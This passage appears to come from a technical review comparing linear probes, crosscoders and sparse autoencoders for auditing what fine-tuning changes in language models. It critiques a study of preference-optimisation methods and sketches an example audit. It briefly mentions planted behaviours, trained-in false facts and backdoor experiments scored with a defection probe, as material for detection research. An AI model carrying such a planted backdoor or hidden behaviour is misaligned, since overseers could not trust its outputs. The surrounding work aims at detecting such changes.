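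A simple calculation shows why this matters for ADL. Suppose training on one topic shifts every activation by a vector of length 1. Suppose also that if the data is split equally between 100 topics, each contributes a shift of length 0.01 at right angles to the others. The total shift then has length √(100·0.01²) = 0.1, and each topic accounts for 1% of its squared length. Reading the average would produce a mixture of 100 topics, each hard to recognise.

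Real training probably weakens the trace even more. Always representing "cake" helps the model predict documents about cakes but makes its predictions worse on other text, so when the data includes other subjects, training also pushes against the constant shift. This would explain why a small amount of web text had such a large effect. Minder, Slocum and colleagues also tried ADL on ordinary chat fine-tuning and found little or no trace.

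Finding one narrow change on top of broad post-training looks more promising. A further test compared the fine-tuned models with the original base models, so the difference included all the chat training as well as the false facts. The agent did about as well as before. But the false facts were trained in last, with no other data mixed in, which is the easiest case.

Dictionaries may do better with diffuse changes, because they don't depend on a shift that is the same on every text. The BatchTopK crosscoders described earlier found interpretable latents in ordinary chat models, including several for refusal. But there is no complete list of what chat training changes, so it's unclear how much the dictionaries missed. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten of its models, but each had a narrow change, so that result doesn't measure how well dictionaries find diffuse ones.

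A more realistic test would plant a behaviour in a small part of a large and varied training set. Laubrock's training study comes close, because correctly labelled news texts made up only about 9% of the examples and the model still learned to judge new ones well. A model can therefore learn a planted behaviour from a much more diluted mixture than the one on which the ADL agents failed. Running ADL or a crosscoder on Laubrock's models would be a good next test because they already have matched controls.

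## Probes and crosscoders on the same models

Most of the studies so far used either probes or learned dictionaries, so they can't show whether the two methods would agree about the same fine-tune. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, used both, along with SAEs, on three small chat models: SmolLM3-3B, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They tuned copies of each model with six methods of preference optimisation, using LoRA and versions of UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferred and rejected answers:

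- **PPO** is the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for training against a reward model.
- **GRPO** is a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that beat the group's average.
- **DPO** is the pairwise method from the toxicity studies.
- **SimPO** works much like DPO but without the frozen copy of the starting model.
- **ORPO** adds a penalty based on the odds of the two answers to ordinary supervised fine-tuning.
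- **KTO** learns from single answers marked good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs.

The paper calls the three starting models "base", but they are public chat checkpoints that had already been instruction-tuned. Its results therefore describe further training of a chat model, and the models may have learned much about preferred answers before the study began.

### A probe on pairs of answers

For each pair, Sinha and colleagues record the last token's activation after the chosen answer and after the rejected one, and subtract:

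Δ = x(chosen) − x(rejected)

They label Δ as 1 and −Δ as 0 and fit a logistic regression to 10,000 pairs at every layer. Because every example has a mirror image, the best offset is zero, and the probe's accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher w·x. (The appendix gives the position as the final prompt token. That can't be right for the probe, because the prompt's tokens can't draw on the answer, so Δ would be zero.)

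The table shows the AUC of a refitted probe at each model's best layer, with the layer in brackets.

| Tuning method | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.851 (19) | 0.906 (11) | 0.938 (24) |
| PPO | 0.852 (18) | 0.907 (11) | 0.938 (22) |
| SimPO | 0.852 (18) | 0.907 (11) | 0.938 (24) |
| DPO | 0.853 (18) | 0.876 (13) | 0.908 (20) |
| ORPO | 0.855 (18) | 0.860 (25) | 0.912 (22) |
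| GRPO | 0.904 (19) | 0.959 (13) | 0.967 (20) |
| KTO | 0.971 (22) | 0.980 (24) | 0.988 (25) |

KTO and GRPO made preferences easier to decode in all three models, while DPO and ORPO made them harder to decode in Llama and Qwen. These differences are too large to be noise from the choice of test pairs. For example, DPO lowered the probe's accuracy on Llama from 84.4% to 80.3%, and the standard error with 10,000 pairs is about 0.4 percentage points.

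PPO and SimPO stayed within 0.001 of the starting model every time. The paper concludes that these methods preserve the model's geometry, but these runs may have hardly changed the models. Tsatsos left out some models trained with reinforcement learning for this reason. Reporting how far the activations moved in each run would distinguish the two explanations.

Better decodability did not come with better answers. On MT-Bench, a test in which another model grades conversations, all three models scored slightly lower after KTO than before it. ORPO cut Llama's average from 6.33 to 2.12 and Qwen's from 7.35 to 5.41, so ORPO's probe results for those two come from damaged models. No other run changed the average by more than 0.3 points.

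The KTO result is the most striking, but its cause is unclear. Sinha and colleagues attribute it to a setting that makes KTO penalise bad answers more than it rewards good ones, but their appendix lists both weights as 1.0, which removes that asymmetry. They also took each model's probe pairs from the "corresponding" version of UltraFeedback. KTO's version consists of separate answers, each marked good or bad, so its probe may have had a different and easier task. Running the starting model's probe on every version would show how much of the gain comes from the data.

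Another possibility is that the tuned models had already seen the probe's test pairs, because a pair held out from the probe may still have been used to fine-tune a model on the same dataset. A model trained to make some answers likely and others unlikely could retain information about which were which, and a probe could detect that information even if the model had learned nothing general about good answers.

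### Sorting latents by length and angle

Sinha and colleagues then trained a crosscoder for each tuned model and its starting model. They averaged activations over three neighbouring layers and kept at most 400 latents active at a time. To sort the latents, they used the angle between the two decoder vectors and the tuned model's share of their combined length:

ρ = |d(tuned)|/(|d(base)| + |d(tuned)|)

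At ρ = 0.5, the two vectors are equally long. Latents with a low ρ count as exclusive to the starting model, and those with a high ρ count as exclusive to the tuned model. The rest are shared, and the angle between their vectors and the vectors' relative length show whether fine-tuning preserved, amplified, attenuated or redirected them.

The cut-offs in the appendix make these classes hard to interpret. The limit for "tuned-only" is 0.5 in 17 of the 18 runs, so a latent falls into that class if its vector is even slightly longer in the tuned model. The limit for "base-only" is 0.4, so a latent falls into that class if its tuned vector is less than two thirds as long as its base vector. Minder and colleagues call a latent exclusive only if one vector is at most a fifth as long as the other. In those 17 runs, no shared latent could count as amplified, because any latent that grew would already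 be "tuned-only". Two further cut-offs divide the shared range, but in the same 17 runs the one meant to be lower is set above the one meant to be upper, so no latent can fall between them.

The exception is ORPO on Llama, where the cut-off for "tuned-only" is 0.78. At that cut-off, a latent could be 3.5 times as long in the tuned model as in the starting model and still count as shared. The paper reports that ORPO and KTO share the most features with their starting models, but for ORPO on Llama, the cut-off alone could explain this.

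The dictionaries are also small in practice, because between 94% and 97% of the latents were dead (no longer firing) by the end of training. Llama's dictionary has 24,576 latents, eight times the 3,072 entries in the model's activations, but only about 800 to 1,200 were still in use. Around 200 of them were active on a typical input, so the average live latent fired on roughly a fifth of all inputs, which is a lot for a feature that is supposed to be sparse. If the class shares include dead latents, they mostly describe vectors that stopped learning early.

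The probe results determined which layers the crosscoders cover, so agreement between the two methods is not independent confirmation. On Llama, the crosscoder for PPO covers layers 10 to 12 and the one for ORPO covers layers 24 to 26, so a difference between them could come from depth as easily as from the tuning method. The training statistics seem to vary with the layer. The Llama crosscoders for DPO and GRPO both cover layers 12 to 14, and they explained almost the same share of variance in the starting model (77.60% and 77.56%) and had almost the same share of dead latents (95.4% and 95.5%), even though the probes showed that one method lowered decodability and the other raised it.

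### Can rotation explain what DPO did?

Sinha and colleagues say that DPO reduces decodability by rotating shared features, and ORPO by weakening them. But rotating the whole activation space doesn't change a refitted probe's accuracy, because the probe's weights can rotate with it. Rotation can lower accuracy only if some features rotate differently from others.

For example, one feature might track whether people prefer an answer, and move the activation 2 units along the first coordinate for preferred answers. Another might track the answer's length, which is unrelated to preference here, and vary along the second coordinate with a standard deviation of 3. Every direction also has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best probe reads the first coordinate, with a d' of 2 and an AUC of 0.92.

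| What fine-tuning does | d' | AUC of a refitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 0.92 |
| Turns both features by 60° together | 2 | 0.92 |
| Turns the preference feature by 60° towards an unused direction | 2 | 0.92 |
| Turns the preference feature by 60° towards the length feature | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Halves the preference feature | 1 | 0.76 |
| Halves both features and the noise | 2 | 0.92 |

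In the fourth row, the gap between the classes becomes (1, 1.73). The second coordinate now has a variance of 3² + 1² = 10, so the best achievable separation is

d' = √(1²/1 + 1.73²/10) = 1.14

Without the noise, a probe could separate the two features perfectly unless they pointed in exactly the same direction. Reading the row backwards also shows that a 60-degree turn can raise the AUC from 0.79 to 0.92, so knowing that many features turned doesn't tell us whether a probe should do better or worse.

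The explanation for DPO could still be right, but it needs evidence about the features the preference probe uses. The crosscoder's classes include every latent, even those unrelated to preference. A direct test would check whether the latents most aligned with the probe's weights turned towards other active latents. Applying the starting model's probe to the DPO model would also show whether the old direction had stopped working.

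Sinha and colleagues also say that the new representations after DPO occupy directions orthogonal to the original ones. That alone would make a probe transferred from the original model fail, while a probe refitted on the DPO model would still work. They acknowledge that they ran no ablation or activation patching, and ask readers to treat their claims as evidence about features, not about what causes the models' behaviour.

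### Numbers that don't fit in the SAE results

For the SAEs, Sinha and colleagues tracked one "anchor" latent per model family, the one with the highest average value. They report a dictionary size of 4,096, but the three anchors are numbered 15132, 6910 and 10154, which are all too high for a dictionary of that size. Either the stated size is wrong or these results come from other SAEs.

They also report that ORPO reduced the anchor's median value in Qwen by 400%. A latent's value can't go below zero, so it can fall by at most 100%. Perhaps they meant that the value fell to a quarter of what it was, a drop of 75%.

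As described, training would have ended before the learning rate reached its maximum. Training on 200,000 tokens in batches of 2,048 takes about 98 steps, but the learning rate is supposed to rise for the first 100.

The paper claims that tuning consistently makes a model harder for an SAE to reconstruct, but this doesn't match its own numbers either. In Qwen, the SAE explained 94.1% of the variance in the starting model and between 96.9% and 98.2% after DPO, GRPO, ORPO or SimPO. The SAEs for these models use activations from different layers, which could account for either a rise or a fall in the variance explained.

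The probe results don't depend on any of this, so they remain the stronger part of the study, while the dictionaries mostly add hypotheses.

### Probes against sparse autoencoders

Other work compares SAEs with simpler methods, usually inside a single model. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) suggest thinking of an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. Each latent computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, as a probe does, and then applies a threshold. But a probe learns its weights from labelled examples, while an SAE learns them by reconstructing activations.

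Sparse probing uses latents as inputs to a classifier. An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they can't add information. They can only make the information already there easier to use, for instance when there are few labels and one latent already matches the concept. A crosscoder computes each latent from both models, so a classifier on its latents could recognise a concept using the base model's activations even if the fine-tuned model had lost it. Such a classifier therefore can't replace a separate probe on each model.

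The choice of concepts strongly affects these comparisons. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a case study in sparse probing, lists nine scores for each dataset. On one dataset, they all lie between 0.991 and 1.000, too close together for a useful comparison. On another, from the GLUE language benchmark, they range from 0.551 to 0.856.

*AxBench* (2025) found that even simple baselines outperform SAEs at steering. The benchmark gives a model ordinary instructions and steers it to include a concept, such as baseball, in its answers. A judge model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a low rating on any of them lowers it sharply. Asking the model to include the concept worked much better than steering with SAE latents.

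Jørgensen and Hansen offer what they call a partial rebuttal. They ran posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, through Gemma 2 9B and recorded how often each latent fired on each post. They then matched latents to users' tags, looking for latents that fired on most posts with a given tag and few without it. They kept the 50 best matches that also passed a test of influence on the model's output, and chose a separate steering strength for each latent, where *AxBench* had used one strength for all. With these changes, the SAE came close to *AxBench*'s figure for LoRA but fell short of prompting.

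SAE directions can work well for steering, but finding the good ones required labels, which SAEs are supposed to make unnecessary. The result also covers only the best 50 matches, so it doesn't show whether the dictionary has a latent for a particular concept an auditor cares about.

The fairest comparison of probes and crosscoders would score both against the same planted change. Mahmoud and colleagues scored SAE latents and a defection probe this way in their backdoor experiments. Adding a crosscoder trained without the trigger, and probes trained on 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 labelled examples, would show how many labels a probe needs to outperform the crosscoder.

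### What each method costs

The table compares a probe with the crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B and its chat version.

| | Linear probe | Crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 450 prompts for Tsatsos, 10,000 pairs for Sinha and colleagues | None for training |
| Text | The labelled examples | At least 50 million tokens |
| Numbers to learn | 2,305 | About 680 million |
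| Human work | Writing and checking labels beforehand | Reading latents afterwards: 134 or 3,176 chat-only latents, depending on the type of crosscoder |
| Next fine-tuned version | Reuse or refit | Train again |

The crosscoder's 680 million parameters come from 73,728 latents, each with an encoder vector and a decoder vector for each model, and 2,304 entries in every vector. That is about a quarter of the size of the language model. A probe for the same layer has 2,304 weights and an offset, and scoring a prompt takes a single dot product.

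Crosscoders can need much less compute on very small models, and the one for TinyStories took under an hour. Jørgensen and Hansen's work gives an idea of how much compute it takes to label an existing dictionary. For most of the Stack Exchange sites, the whole experiment ran within 24 hours on one H100 node.

Having people read the latents may take more time than the computing. At five minutes per latent, 134 latents take about 11 hours and 3,176 take about 265. Latent Scaling can shorten the list and make what remains easier to interpret. When Minder and colleagues scored automatic descriptions of the latents, the L1 crosscoder's falsely exclusive latents were clearly harder to interpret than its genuinely exclusive ones. Automatic descriptions save reading time, but a person still has to check the ones that matter.

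A probe takes less work with each new version of a model, since the labelled prompts stay useful even when the probe has to be refitted. A crosscoder is specific to one pair of models. SAEs fall in between, because an SAE trained on a base model can sometimes be reused on the chat version. Tsatsos cites a 2024 test by Kissane and colleagues in which an SAE from the base version of Mistral-7B preserved 98.85% of the chat version's next-word performance, compared with 99.01% for an SAE trained on the chat version. Reusing the base model's SAE worked poorly on the first version of Gemma 2B.

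### Which questions each method answers

| Question | Linear probe | Crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Can a linear classifier still decode a named concept? | Yes: refit the probe and compare held-out scores | Only indirectly, if some latent happens to match the concept |
| Did the concept's direction move? | Partly: a transferred probe shows whether the old direction still works, and concept directions give an angle | For shared latents, the angle between the decoder vectors gives an estimate |
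| Which unexpected features appeared? | No: someone has to name the concept first | It suggests candidates, which need checks for sparsity artefacts and for old features in new contexts |
| Does the feature drive behaviour? | Not without an intervention | Not without an intervention |
| Which part of the training data caused the change? | Not without a control fine-tune | Not without a control fine-tune |

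A crosscoder can suggest a concept that nobody thought to test, and a probe can then test that concept cheaply on new data.

### One audit with both methods

Suppose an auditor wants to know what chat training changed in Gemma-2-2B. The auditor trains a BatchTopK crosscoder, sorts the latents by norm ratio, checks them with Latent Scaling and reads the texts that activate them most. Minder and colleagues found one latent that fires when the user states something false. Before going further, the auditor should turn this impression into a rule that other people can apply, such as "the user's message contains a factual error".

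The auditor next writes prompts that follow the rule but don't come from the texts used to find the latent. Pairs work well, such as one message that says Paris is the capital of France and another that says Lyon is. About 450 prompts were enough for Tsatsos. The auditor can also hold out whole topics, such as geography, history or medicine, and run a text-only classifier for comparison.

First, the auditor should check how well the latent fits its description. If the latent fires on 40% of the false statements and almost none of the true ones, the description is probably too broad, and the latent may cover only some kinds of error. If it fires on nearly every false statement and many true ones, the description is too narrow.

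The next step is to train one probe on each model, then also apply the chat model's probe unchanged to the base model. The AUC values in this table are invented to show how to interpret different results.

| Base model's own probe | Chat model's own probe | Chat model's probe on the base model | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | Both models represent the error along a similar direction, so the latent may reflect a stronger signal or a new use of it |
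| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 | Both models contain the information, but the chat model's direction works poorly in the base model |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.55 | Chat training made the error much easier to decode |

In the first two cases, it would be wrong to report that chat training taught the model to recognise false statements, even though the latent was chat-only in the crosscoder. The third case supports such a claim, as long as the chat template doesn't explain the gain. The auditor should check this by repeating the probes at the tokens of the message itself.

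Finally, an intervention tests whether the latent affects behaviour. The auditor counts how often the chat model corrects a false statement, then subtracts the latent's contribution from the activations and counts again. Suppose corrections drop from 70% to 30%, while subtracting random vectors of the same size leaves them at 68%. This would be good evidence that the chat model uses the latent to correct people, provided its answers to other questions stay the same. If the correction rate doesn't change, the model may spread the concept over several latents, and removing the probe's direction would be a sensible next test.

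The auditor still has to test whether the latent explains the difference between the two models, by adding the latent's contribution to the base model's activations and letting the base model's upper layers finish the answer. If the base model corrects people 20% of the time, the chat model 70%, and the patched base model 60%, the patch reproduces 40 of the 50 percentage points between the models. If the patch has no effect, chat training probably also changed how later layers respond to the latent.

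If an auditor tests all 134 chat-only latents in this way at the usual 5% significance level, about seven would pass by chance even if none had any effect. The auditor should therefore use one set of prompts to choose the promising latents and a second set, unused until then, to confirm them.

The audit can also start with a probe. If the developer's old probe for harmful requests stops working on a new version of the model but a refitted probe works well, the developer knows that something changed but not what. A crosscoder trained on the two versions can show which latents align with the old probe's weights and which align with the new one's. Reading a few dozen of these latents takes an afternoon.
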